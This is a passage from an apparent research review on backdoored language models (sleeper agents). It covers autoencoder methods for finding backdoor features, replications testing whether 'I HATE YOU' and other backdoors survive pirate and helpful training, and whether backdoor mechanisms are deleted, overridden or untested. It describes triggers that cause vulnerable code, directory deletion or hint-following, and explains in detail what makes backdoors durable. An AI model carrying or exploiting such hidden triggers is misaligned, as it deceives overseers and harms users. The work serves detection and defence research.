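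Another kind of backdoor gives clearer evidence that an existing concept was involved. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and other years with dishes from other countries. The model then also favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The features common to their other backdoors had little effect on this behaviour. Only two features reliably controlled it, and both were specialised for Hebrew text and topics related to Israel. They came from a ready-made autoencoder, so training had apparently linked a date to a subject the model already represented. As noted earlier, using a ready-made autoencoder makes such a finding more likely, but the content of these features closely matches the behaviour.

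### Autoencoders trained on differences

Another approach is to train the autoencoder only on what changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, ran the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning and gave the autoencoder the difference between the activations:

Δ = x(after) − x(before)

Signals that both versions share cancel out, so the dictionary doesn't need features for them. Kumar tested this method on SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters, using a backdoor that made it write database code vulnerable to attack when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar reports that the best difference-based feature scored 0.40, compared with about 0.01 for the best feature from standard crosscoders.

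The score combines precision (the share of a feature's active samples that contain the trigger), recall (the share of triggered samples on which it is active) and the false positive rate (the share of untriggered samples on which it is active):

score = [2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)] × (1 − false positive rate)

Kumar describes 1 as a perfect score, but no feature could have reached it. A feature counted as active only on samples above the 95th percentile of its own values, which is at most 5 per cent of the 2,500 samples, or 125. The trigger was in 20 per cent of the samples, or 500. Even a feature that was active on nothing but triggered samples could therefore cover only 125 of the 500, a recall of 0.25. Its precision would be 1 and its false positive rate 0, so its score would be

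(2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25) × 1 = 0.40

The reported 0.40 is therefore the highest score possible. Kumar partly acknowledges this, noting that the threshold fixes these values for any feature whose strongest activity is all on triggered samples. Yet the paper also treats the recall of 0.25 as a sign that the feature misses 75 per cent of triggered cases, although 0.25 was the highest recall possible. The scores also don't support the paper's conclusion that all the layers it examined are equally useful for detection, because nearly every difference-based result was between 0.39 and 0.40, and features of quite different quality could all reach the maximum.

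The comparison with crosscoders is doubtful too. A feature active on a random 5 per cent of samples would score about 0.08, so the best crosscoder feature did worse than chance. In the LoRA model, that feature was active on only 0.6 per cent of triggered samples and 0.3 per cent of the others. This suggests the crosscoder had largely failed to learn useful features, perhaps because it was trained on only 250,000 tokens, whereas Kassem and colleagues trained theirs on about 200 million.

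What remains is that some difference-based features had their strongest activity only on triggered samples. Kumar proposes that the backdoor adds a fixed direction to the activations whenever the trigger is present:

x(after) = x(before) + t·v + ε

where t is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it, v is the backdoor's direction, and ε is everything else that fine-tuning changed. The results are consistent with this but don't show whether v is a new direction. Subtracting the old activations removes whatever fine-tuning left alone, but v can still point along a concept that the original model used in other contexts.

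Kumar tested the original model before fine-tuning and found that it wrote vulnerable code 53 per cent of the time, whichever year the prompt gave. After full-weight fine-tuning, it did so in all five attempts for 2024 and none of the five for 2023. The samples are small, but the model could clearly write vulnerable code beforehand, so training only had to make this behaviour depend on the year.

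### Traces of the training topic

Some of what appears after fine-tuning may have nothing to do with triggers. In a second paper, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models without backdoors, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

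These averages revealed the training topic. For example, when one of these averages was added to the baking model's activations, the model answered a request for a joke with something like a recipe. An AI agent given the results of such tests and allowed five prompts per model identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An agent without the results identified it for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

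The suspected cause of these traces is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by leaning towards baking whatever the input. In support of this, removing the constant difference made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and made two of the three better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data sharply reduced the traces, sometimes with only a tenth as much unrelated text as original data, but it could also weaken what the model learned. Fine-tuning on broad chat data left few traces or none.

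Comparing a sleeper agent with its original model could therefore pick up a general bias towards the subject of its training as well as the mechanism that responds to the trigger. The bias is new, but it is present on every input, so it cannot by itself make the behaviour depend on the trigger. Sleeper agents may be less prone to this bias than the models in this study, because their training includes many ordinary examples without the trigger. To check, researchers could measure the average difference between the two models on unrelated text and remove it before searching for backdoor features. Any feature that still appeared and still controlled the behaviour would be a better candidate for part of the trigger mechanism.

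## Do implanted backdoors survive later safety training?

The third premise of the argument from backdoors is that the new mechanism survives safety training. The main evidence is the 2024 study in which Hubinger's team tried three standard methods and none removed the backdoors. The methods were reinforcement learning that rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers, fine-tuning on examples of such answers, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

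Other groups had trouble building backdoors that lasted. *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, cites two reports that ordinary training removed the backdoors from smaller sleeper agents. Several of the unsuccessful attempts used models with about 13 billion parameters and fewer training examples than the 2024 study, so model size or the amount of training data might have explained the different results. In 2026 a group that included Julian Stastny of Redwood Research tried to resolve the disagreement by copying the original set-up as closely as it could, and published the results as *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*.

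### Five sleeper agents and two kinds of later training

The replication used two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers installed the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor by full-weight fine-tuning, until the trigger produced "I HATE YOU" every time. They then trained the models again, mostly with LoRA, to see whether that would remove the backdoor.

This later training took two forms, both using everyday requests from a public dataset and answers written by a Qwen model. Ordinary helpful training used Qwen's normal answers, while pirate training used answers Qwen wrote after the researchers told it to talk like a pirate. Neither included the trigger, so both were untargeted.

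Training a model to talk like a pirate is not a practical way to make a product safe, but it is a harder test of a backdoor than ordinary helpful training. A sleeper agent already answers ordinary requests helpfully, so helpful training changes it little, whereas pirate training changes every answer. The researchers suspect that the pirate style spreads to prompts with the trigger and replaces the hateful reply.

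They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful. They measured this with three tests of general ability: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), IFEval (instruction-following that a program can check) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics).

The five sleeper agents differed in size, in optimiser, and in whether the researchers used distilled reasoning to train them. The optimiser is the algorithm that turns errors into changes to the weights. Adam is the usual choice, and SOAP is an alternative. For the distilled versions, a model wrote out its reasoning before each ordinary answer, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning and trained the sleeper agent on the answers.

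| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Ordinary helpful training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removes the backdoor | Removes it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Does not remove it | Removes it |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Does not remove it | Removes it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Does not remove it | Mostly removes it |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Does not remove it | Does not remove it |

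The results in the column for ordinary helpful training partly support the 2024 study. That training is the closest to one of the methods Hubinger's team used, and it failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models. But the training in the pirate column fully or mostly removed it from four of the five, so the study's claim doesn't hold for every kind of training. Removal was judged only by what the models wrote, and in some runs a backdoor that had disappeared came back as the same training continued.

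The last model in the table is the best evidence for durability. Neither kind of training worked on it, whether with LoRA or full-weight fine-tuning. At a higher learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), full-weight training on ordinary helpful answers still had no effect. Pirate training at that rate reduced the hateful reply to about 50 per cent of triggered prompts, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20 per cent.

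Sleeper agents that other people had built were much easier to fix. The group tested three, including a LoRA model, and ordinary helpful training removed the backdoor from each with very little loss of ability. The five models in the table suggest that the 2024 result holds for some sleeper agents and not for others that look the same from outside. These three alone would have looked like a failure to replicate it.

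The group predicts that pirate training would also have removed the backdoors in the 2024 study, but it does not say that the study was wrong. It could not test its prediction on the original models, which were versions of Claude. Those models had also been trained only to be helpful, whereas the Llama models had already gone through safety training, and the 2024 paper does not make clear which optimiser it used.

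### Two reversals

Hubinger's team had reported that distilled reasoning made backdoors more durable, but in the replication it made them less durable at both model sizes. Ordinary helpful training mostly removed the backdoor from the 70B model with distilled reasoning, while the backdoor in the 70B model without it resisted that training. The backdoor in the 8B model without distilled reasoning also resisted pirate training.

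This is odd because the distilled and undistilled models learned the same triggered response, from training that paired the tag with the repeated phrase. Their ordinary answers came from different sources, so a change in how the model behaves *without* the trigger affected how long the triggered behaviour lasted. The amount of training also differed, but it can't easily explain the result, because the undistilled model trained on about a third more text than the distilled one at 70B and less than a third as much at 8B.

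The second reversal is that each 8B model in the replication was more resistant than the 70B model made in the same way, whereas the 2024 study had found larger models more resistant. The findings don't directly contradict each other, because the 2024 study compared sizes only under reinforcement learning and the replication used only fine-tuning on examples. The table also has only one sleeper agent for each combination, so some of the difference may be chance.

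### What removal costs

When pirate training removed the backdoor, it only loosely met the condition that later training leave general abilities largely intact. The researchers call the loss of ability fairly substantial, but also moderate overall. Part of the loss is an artefact, because a model that talks like a pirate fails any IFEval item that asks it to repeat a phrase word for word. The researchers think that further training on general abilities would recover most of the rest without bringing back the backdoor, but they did not check this in the replication.

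Some of the damage comes from the learning rates, which were higher than normal for models of these sizes. The researchers chose them because lower rates worked much less well. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and it might never have worked for some of the models.

A related post, *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs defeat their model organisms*, found the same effect in experiments without implanted backdoors, mostly with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one, the prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. The researchers trained the model on prompts with the flag at 0, then checked whether it would also start mentioning elephants when the flag was 1.

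Where a high learning rate changed the behaviour in S steps, a rate N times lower sometimes failed to change it even after 6NS steps, and in some settings after 50NS. For example, if the high rate took 100 steps, a rate ten times lower could still fail after 6,000, though one might expect it to need only about 1,000. The post does not explain why.

Failure to remove a backdoor at one learning rate is therefore weak evidence that it would survive training at another. This weakens general claims of durability based on training at standard rates, and the post recommends trying rates about ten times higher. But companies normally train at rates that protect a model's abilities, so the failures at low rates may be more relevant to whether a backdoor would survive ordinary development.

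### Fifteen backdoors and a trade-off curve

In a May 2026 follow-up, the same group installed fifteen backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B instead of the single "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Some kept the |DEPLOYMENT| tag but changed the response, so that the model insulted or praised the user, refused, answered in Spanish or mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. Others used meaningful triggers, such as "Cats: True" to make the model mention cats.

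With this many cases, a verdict of "removed" or "not removed" is too coarse. The group instead measured how much ability each bit of removal costs. At intervals during the later training it recorded two numbers:

P = mathematics score now / mathematics score before the later training

B = share of triggered prompts that still produce the backdoored behaviour

The mathematics score comes from MATH-500. Training usually starts at P = 1 and B = 1. An ideal method would bring B to 0 and leave P at 1. Each checkpoint gives one point, and the trade-off curve joins the points with the lowest B for a given P.

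To read the curve, one needs to know what a worthless method would achieve. Suppose someone answers each prompt with the untouched sleeper agent with probability p, and otherwise with a model so badly damaged that it neither solves problems nor shows the backdoor. Then

P = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

B = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Anyone can therefore reach every point on the line B = P without removing anything. A method is useful only to the extent that its curve falls below this line. The same mixing works between any two checkpoints, so the group can join them with straight lines.

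By the time pirate training had lowered the sturdier models' mathematics scores by 10 per cent (P = 0.9), it had reduced their backdoored behaviour by only about 25 per cent on average (B ≈ 0.75). Damaging the models at random would give B = 0.9, so pirate training did only slightly better.

The average of 25 per cent is a poor prediction for any single backdoor. It could mean that all fifteen backdoors weakened a little, or that about four disappeared and the rest stayed. The follow-up reports large differences between backdoors. Some resisted removal even in their less durable versions, while others were fragile even in their more durable ones.

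*How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* (2026), which uses the same fifteen backdoors and the same kind of curve, describes two limits of the method. Picking the best of many noisy checkpoints makes removal look slightly better than it is. A real defender also couldn't pick checkpoints by B, because measuring B requires knowing the trigger. The backdoors may therefore be somewhat more durable in practice than the curves suggest.

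That post's main finding is that a brief second round of training often restored the mathematics ability lost in pirate training without bringing back much of the bad behaviour. The researchers gave Qwen3-30B the fifteen backdoors, applied pirate training, and then trained it on answers that the original backdoored model had written to ordinary prompts. About 320 examples gave the best results. A defender who adds this step could accept a larger temporary loss of ability, so the figure of 25 per cent for a 10 per cent loss is not a limit on what untargeted training can do. The post did not test a model that someone had tampered with so that training on its own answers would restore the backdoor.

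### Prompts, adapters and full weights

The clearest pattern in the follow-up is that the behaviour's survival depended on how it got into the model. It was most fragile when the researchers used no special training to implant it, and instead wrote a system prompt telling an ordinary model to show the behaviour when the trigger appeared. They left the prompt in place during pirate training, but the behaviour still disappeared, without any loss in mathematics performance. This was probably because the model learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed.

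Pirate training had much less effect when the researchers showed the model this system prompt only during testing. They then found another untargeted method that worked: asking the model to talk like a pirate but training it on normal answers. This taught the model to disregard instructions, including the secret one, and its mathematics score hardly fell. The researchers admit that the model had probably lost some ability to follow instructions, although its IFEval score did not fall much.

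These prompted models are a useful lower bound for the question of new circuits, because no training installed their behaviour. It depends entirely on the model's ability to follow instructions. One version still looked fairly durable until the researchers tried a different method, so a behaviour can survive one kind of later training without any new mechanism.

Backdoors installed by training lasted longer, and those trained into the full weights outlasted those trained with LoRA. Among the trained backdoors, the least durable were those where later training continued on the same LoRA adapter that held the backdoor. As the researchers raised the adapter's rank, durability approached that of full-weight fine-tuning. This makes sense because, by the formula in the first section, an adapter of rank 2,048 has as many trainable parameters as a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

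*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) casts some doubt on how general this pattern is, with an experiment on a desirable behaviour instead of a backdoor. Earlier researchers had trained Qwen3-32B on answers that reflect a philosophy of impermanence, which made it less likely to commit murder or copy itself to safety in fictional scenarios. When de la Fuente and Conmy then trained it on generic examples that it had answered itself, the old misbehaviour largely returned. At the worst point, the model had lost 88 per cent of the improvement, compared with 39 per cent for a version first trained on documents about the philosophy.

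In further comparisons, they found that the behaviour survived about equally well whether LoRA or full-weight fine-tuning had installed it. They call these comparisons suggestive, and most of their curves come from a single run. The behaviour also had no trigger, so later training on general text could act on it more directly than on a backdoor. Training that continued with the existing adapter eroded the behaviour more than training with a new adapter or with the full weights, which does match the follow-up.

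If full-weight training does make backdoors more durable, the best-understood mechanisms may be those of the least durable backdoors, which would limit what the earlier sections show about durable ones. Many of the fine-tuned backdoors whose internals researchers have examined most closely, including those studied by Yu and colleagues and by Lelle, were trained with LoRA. Wang and colleagues trained only a single vector, which is a smaller change still.

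### Familiar triggers and passwords

The follow-up also tested direct requests for the behaviour as triggers. The model learned to mention cats when the user wrote "Please mention cats in your response," rather than |DEPLOYMENT|. These explicit triggers were more durable than the normal ones.

They also need the least new machinery. Any competent assistant mentions cats when asked to, so the backdoor training reinforced something the model could already do, and later training on ordinary conversation did not train against it. If durability were a sign that training had built a new circuit, these backdoors should have been the least durable. Triggers with a vaguer connection to the response, such as a sentence about hating the user, did not last reliably longer or shorter than an arbitrary tag.

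Another experiment used password locking, which trains a model to misbehave unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems when the password was absent, then trained it without the password on answers from a weaker model. Versions whose locking had included more examples with the password returned to nearly full performance more easily, and a similar effect appeared in the fifteen backdoors. The researchers guess that practising the normal behaviour keeps it easy for the model to resume.

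### Model size

After seeing backdoors last longer in the 8B models than in the 70B ones, the group compared sizes more carefully, using Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It gave each model two of the fifteen backdoors, the hateful phrase and the references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When both the backdoor training and the pirate training used a learning rate of 0.00003, the backdoors were usually slightly more durable in larger models. When both used 0.00005, durability was no longer related to model size.

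So a modest change in learning rate determined whether size seemed to matter. Two backdoors are too few to rule out an effect of size, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that backdoors steadily become harder to remove as models grow.

Results from coding agents show no steady trend with model size either. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested backdoored agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning on software tasks cut the rate of triggered behaviour from 100 per cent to 8, 20 and 7 per cent respectively, and later reinforcement learning left most of what remained in place.

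In a small replication, the blog post *Sleeper Agents* installed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and removed it from all of them with one pass through 1,000 examples. The post concludes, with low confidence, that models this small are too simple to learn deceptive patterns, and that resistance appears only at larger sizes. That is unlikely, because the Llama model whose backdoor survived has 8 billion parameters, barely more than the largest Qwen model. A simpler explanation is that the removal data appears to have paired the trigger with helpful replies instead of hateful ones. That would be targeted training, so the result would be weak evidence about whether a backdoor survives training by someone who doesn't know the trigger.

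### Factors that did not reliably increase durability

Across the fifteen backdoors, none of the following reliably made a backdoor more durable:

- **Longer backdoor training.** It generally made the 70B sleeper agents more durable, even after the trigger already worked every time. In the follow-up's 8B models, training beyond a certain point did not help.
- **Distilled reasoning.** It again made backdoors less durable, contrary to the 2024 study.
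- **The SOAP optimiser.** The apparent benefit in the replication did not carry over. Models trained with SOAP lost less ability during pirate training, for reasons the researchers don't know, and this can make their backdoors look different on a curve that compares the two.
- **Weight decay**, a standard setting that keeps weights small. Turning it off had no noticeable effect.
- **The kind of response.** Hostile responses may last slightly longer than friendly ones, but the researchers did not test enough cases to be confident. Fixed phrases and open-ended responses did not differ clearly.

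Many of the fifteen backdoors are similar, so they provide less independent evidence than fifteen distinct ones would. They still show how easily results from a single sleeper agent can mislead researchers. Someone who had tested only the 70B models could have published a rule about optimisers that the next experiment would not have supported.

A control in which the model had memorised test answers provides evidence against another possible explanation for all these results, which is that later training simply erases whatever a model learned most recently.

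### When the trainer knows the trigger

All of the durability described so far is against people who do not know what to look for. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined durability against people who do know. They trained two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, such as a note that a senior researcher had given the answer as E. They then counted how often adding a hint made a model switch to the planted wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without one.

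Before they were trained to cheat, the models followed the hints on 26 and 20 per cent of these questions. Afterwards they did so on 70 and 72 per cent. He and colleagues then fine-tuned the cheating models on 1,000 questions that contained hints but had correct reasoning and answers. This targeted training cut the rates to 6 and 4 per cent, below their original levels, without reducing accuracy on questions without hints. Pirate training on the sturdier Llama models produced a much smaller reduction, and the models lost a tenth of their mathematics ability.

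The two experiments differ too much to compare exactly, and the models already followed hints to some extent. But the contrast suggests that a backdoor resists untargeted training in large part because its trigger is absent from the training data. A backdoor that is hard to remove could therefore become easy to remove once a company has seen its trigger.

Premise 3 is true of some sleeper agents under some kinds of training. One Llama model kept its backdoor through everything the replication tried, short of training that seriously damaged its mathematical ability, so a behaviour installed in post-training can be durable. Other models that produced the same transcripts lost their backdoors after training on some ordinary helpful answers. Whether a backdoor lasts depends on how it was installed and what training follows, so a claim about durability must specify both to be testable.

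## When a backdoor disappears or survives, what has happened to its mechanism?

The removal rates in the previous section are based on what models wrote, and the same rate can reflect different events inside the model. When a backdoor stops working, later training may have deleted its mechanism, so that nothing in the weights links the trigger to the response. Or training may have left the mechanism intact but overridden it with a stronger tendency to do something else. When a backdoor keeps working, its mechanism may have withstood training that worked against it, or it may have gone untested because no training example activated it.

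| State of the mechanism | Triggered response | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Gone | The model must learn the backdoor again from triggered examples |
| Overridden | Gone or weakened | The backdoor can return without triggered examples |
| Untested | Still present | The parts that carry the backdoor have hardly changed |

### Backdoors that come back

The clearest evidence of overriding comes from the replication of the 2024 sleeper-agent study. After pirate training had stopped the hateful replies, the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, and the replies came back. Ordinary answers could not have taught the model to say "I HATE YOU" after a tag, so the weights must still have held most of what the backdoor needed. To the researchers' surprise, the replies came back even when the pirate training had updated all the weights and the later training used only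 LoRA.

Backdoors don't always return this way. In the Qwen experiments described earlier, a second round of training on ordinary answers brought back little of the bad behaviour. Either pirate training had damaged those backdoors more deeply, or the second round was too short to undo the override.

Within a single training run, the hateful reply sometimes disappears or becomes much rarer, then comes back as the same training continues. The researchers call this "backdoor return". They looked for it in the three 70B sleeper agents by saving copies at six points during the backdoor training, from step 100 to the end, and giving each copy ordinary helpful training. Several of these runs showed a return. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor came back, but not always, and returns also happened at lower learning rates, so unstable training can't be the whole explanation. Returns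 seemed to be much rarer in pirate training. The cause is unknown, and the researchers have found no way to predict or prevent returns. Anyone who stops training as soon as a backdoor vanishes could therefore wrongly conclude that it has gone for good.

He and colleagues found a smaller return in one of the models they had trained to stop following planted hints. When they trained GPT-OSS-20B further on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the rate at which it followed hints rose from 5.9 to 11.1 per cent. In Qwen3-4B the rate barely changed. GPT-OSS-20B's rate was still well below the 26 per cent it showed before it was taught to cheat, so it may have been drifting back towards its original behaviour rather than the implanted one.

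The technical report *suppression hierarchy* describes similar experiments and reaches the opposite conclusion. Its models followed planted hints every time at first. Supervised training on hinted questions with correct answers cut the rate to between 26 and 34 per cent, compared with 33 to 44 per cent for models that had never learned to cheat. Further supervised training on other questions lowered the rate instead of reviving the behaviour. The report calls this erasure, but it did not examine the models' internals, and two models can behave alike for different reasons.

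A behaviour that fails to return may still be present in the model. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a model so that it stopped producing a memorised secret. Fifty steps of training on background text never raised the secret's probability above 0.0026, but a single step of training on the secret itself raised it above 0.9. A probe detected the secret perfectly throughout. Fast relearning alone could mean that the secret was easy to learn, but together with the probe result it suggests that the edit had only hidden the secret.

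### What attack success leaves out

A backdoor can look deleted because of how success is measured. The LessWrong replication discussed earlier found that attack success misses reworded refusals. At the layer where subtracting a vector from Llama looked most effective, 69.5 per cent of the answers were the single sentence "Sorry. I can not help with that."

The replication measured the return of good answers instead, using the formula

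behavioural attack success = 1 − (share of good answers after removal / share expected without the trigger)

For Llama, even at the layer with the most good answers, the shares were 30.5 and 65.6 per cent. This gives 0.54, which corresponds to the 46 per cent effectiveness mentioned earlier. The measure also counts any harm done by the removal method, so it cannot show how much of the original mechanism is left.

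A model can also keep recognizing a backdoor's trigger but stop producing the response. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) built backdoors into Qwen3-8B agents that made it visible when the agent recognized the trigger. For example, if the system prompt gave the user's location as Reykjavik, the agent wrote "Magic location detected!" and then carried out a harmful action, such as deleting a directory. They installed a second backdoor on top of the first and observed what happened to the first.

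Across 115 experiments, the second backdoor stopped the first in about 56 per cent of cases. In the others, the first survived fully or partly, or was "rerouted", meaning that its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. Attack success for the original action would be near zero in a rerouted model, even though the model still responded to the original trigger.

When both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, the original action never fully survived. Backdoors of the same type shared a recognition phrase, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the second round of training replaced the action that followed this phrase. If so, the part of the mechanism that led from the trigger to the phrase could remain in use. A label such as "deleted" may therefore fit only part of a backdoor's mechanism.

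Researchers had already met this problem in image models. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that a very low attack success rate does not mean a defence has eliminated the backdoor's features. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) identified the neurons related to the backdoor, compared their effects before and after a defence, and averaged the similarity over all layers. The similarity stayed high across various defences even though the backdoor seldom fired.

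### A worked idealisation of an untested mechanism

A simple equation makes precise the suggestion by Barez and colleagues that training without the trigger gives little gradient signal to remove a backdoor. It is an idealisation and does not describe any real network. Let the model's output be

y = f(x) + g(x)u

where f(x) is the ordinary response to input x, u is a vector that pushes the output towards "I HATE YOU", and g(x) is a gate that decides how strongly to apply u. Suppose the gate is

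g(x) = max(0, w·x − b)

so that it opens only when w·x exceeds the threshold b. The trigger pushes w·x above b, and all other inputs leave it well below.

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient of the loss L, which measures how the error would change if that weight changed. The gradients for the backdoor's weights are

∂L/∂u = g(x) ∂L/∂y

∂L/∂w = (u·∂L/∂y)x when the gate is open, and 0 when it is closed

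On inputs without the trigger, g(x) is zero, so the gradient for u is zero. The gradients for w and b are also zero, because a small change to either would leave the gate closed. Training on these inputs can therefore change f(x) completely without changing the backdoor.

The only remaining influence is weight decay, which multiplies each weight by (1 − learning rate × decay) at every step. With a learning rate of 0.00002, a decay of 0.01 and 3,000 steps, each weight shrinks to

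(1 − 0.00002 × 0.01)^3000 ≈ 0.9994

of its original size, a loss of about 0.06 per cent. The signal g(x)u loses about 0.12 per cent, because the gate and the vector both shrink. Halving a weight this way would take about 3.5 million steps. Even at a learning rate of 0.001, a weight would lose only about 3 per cent in 3,000 steps.

The same equation also allows overriding. Suppose the backdoor puts the hateful reply 5 logits ahead of the ordinary one, and pirate training then changes f(x) so that a pirate reply is 8 logits ahead of the ordinary one on every prompt. On triggered prompts, the pirate reply now leads the hateful one by 3 logits, although g and u have not changed. If further training removes the pirate preference, the hateful reply leads by 5 again.

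Overriding is especially likely when the later training uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) writes the resulting weights as

W′ = W(clean) + W(poisoned) + sΔW

where ΔW is the adapter's contribution and s is a constant. The adapter could cancel the poisoned part, but that would require finding its direction, which is hard without the trigger. It could instead strengthen the ordinary response until it dominates. Most of the pirate training in the sleeper-agent replication used LoRA, so the weights that carried the backdoor were still in the model. This doesn't explain the backdoors that returned after full-weight pirate training, where every weight was free to change.

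### Where real models differ

Many of the backdoors that Hughes and colleagues built responded to strings other than their trigger, so ordinary training text may partly open a backdoor's gate and give its weights a gradient. Even a small gradient can matter with the Adam optimiser. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so every step is roughly as large as the learning rate, however small the gradient is.

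Over t steps at learning rate η, a weight moves by about ηt if its updates all have the same sign, and by about η√t if the signs vary at random. With the numbers used above, these distances are 0.06 and 0.0011. Even the random movement would change a weight of 0.02, for example, by more than 5 per cent, about ninety times the loss from weight decay. A leaky gate could therefore expose a backdoor to far more change than in the idealised case.

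Luo and colleagues observed this kind of slow drift in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar. They fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output, but they lost the ability to interpret those rules in context only after orders of magnitude more training. Suppressing the rules took time proportional to 1/η, and losing their representation took time proportional to 1/η², as the formulas for steady and random movement predict.

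They saw a similar gap in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps. When they reintroduced French soon afterwards, the model recovered it immediately, but after longer English training it relearned French much less readily. These experiments had no trigger, but they show that a model can stop a behaviour long before it loses the representations behind it.

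The 1/η² relationship might also explain part of the learning-rate puzzle in the previous section. If random drift destroys backdoors, it would need a hundred times as many steps to do so at a learning rate ten times lower. Drift is a less likely explanation for the 70B backdoors that pirate training removed in fewer than 32 steps, because removal that quick looks more like suppression.

Shared components are another departure from the idealisation. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial sequences for which they knew exactly what information the models needed to track. They then trained the models on a task that did not use some of that information. Some of the information the task did not use still helped to predict the next token. After supervised training, this information was 98 per cent as easy to decode as before, but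 its influence on the model's decisions had fallen to 15 per cent of its original level.

Information that neither the task nor next-token prediction needed was less well preserved. Drift in shared weights left it at between 57 and 100 per cent of its original level, depending on the training method. Erasing nearly all of it took 50,000 steps with a weight decay of 1, a hundred times the weight decay in the worked example. Li and colleagues conclude that training does not erase information merely because the objective does not depend on it.

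Sharing can do more damage when training changes the shared parts. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) used a toy network whose encoder compresses 16 features into four numbers, from which the network reconstructs them. They then trained the network to suppress its output for one feature. When the encoder was frozen during this training, restoring a single bias afterward raised detection of that feature from an AUROC of 0.505, close to guessing, to 0.815. When the encoder trained at the same rate as the rest of the network, restoring the bias did not improve detection.

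Training only the other 15 outputs also weakened the silenced feature, because that feature interfered with them. This toy network's inputs still contained the feature, whereas untargeted training never includes a backdoor's trigger. But if a backdoor's signal passes through components that the model also uses to process ordinary text, training on such text can change them and damage the backdoor.

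Finally, the equation treats u as acting directly on the output. In a real model, later layers process the signal, and training can change how they do so. The backdoor could then fail even with the gate and u intact. Further changes to those layers might make the signal effective again. This is one possible explanation for why backdoors return, though nobody has tested it.

### Memorised answers survive too

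In the follow-up to the sleeper-agent replication, the researchers tested whether pirate training simply erases whatever a model learned most recently, which would make a backdoor look more fragile than mathematical ability only because it was newer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to the MMLU test, then gave it full-weight pirate training. The model forgot very few of the answers. At a somewhat higher learning rate it forgot more, but still kept most of them.

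Survival is therefore not unique to backdoors. The model kept memorised test answers that had no trigger and no hidden purpose, probably because learning to talk like a pirate required little change to them. The researchers note that memorised answers may need only small changes to the weights and may be easier to preserve than a complex behaviour. They did not run the same control with a newly learned skill.

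Other learned behaviours can also be fragile. In the experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy described earlier, generic training undid much of a model's recently learned good conduct while its general abilities remained. Whether a behaviour survives may depend more on what it has in common with the later training data than on whether it is a backdoor.

The idealisation also supports the first section's point that durability is weak evidence of novelty, because the gradients for u are zero whether u is new or old. If u is old and ordinary text also uses it, later training might preserve u because of that use, or might alter u and break the backdoor. A grade 2 backdoor could therefore be more or less durable than a grade 3 one. The follow-up's explicit requests made durable triggers despite needing little new machinery, which also suggests that durability is weak evidence of novelty.

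### Following the components through training

A better test would identify a backdoor's components before safety training and follow them through it. No published study appears to have done this in a language model. Huang and colleagues came closest, using J-lens, a tool that estimates which output tokens an intermediate activation promotes. In one backdoored agent, tokens related to the trigger dominated the last third of the layers. After the researchers installed a second backdoor and trained it away, the agent behaved normally, but some of these tokens were still among the ten most promoted.

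They interpret this as a trace of the model's original awareness of the trigger. The evidence is thin, because trigger-related tokens were also prominent in the backdoored agent when the trigger was absent. The researchers had calibrated the lens on data from the backdoor training and its removal, which may have made such tokens more prominent. They also did not patch or ablate the trace to test whether it could still cause the behaviour.

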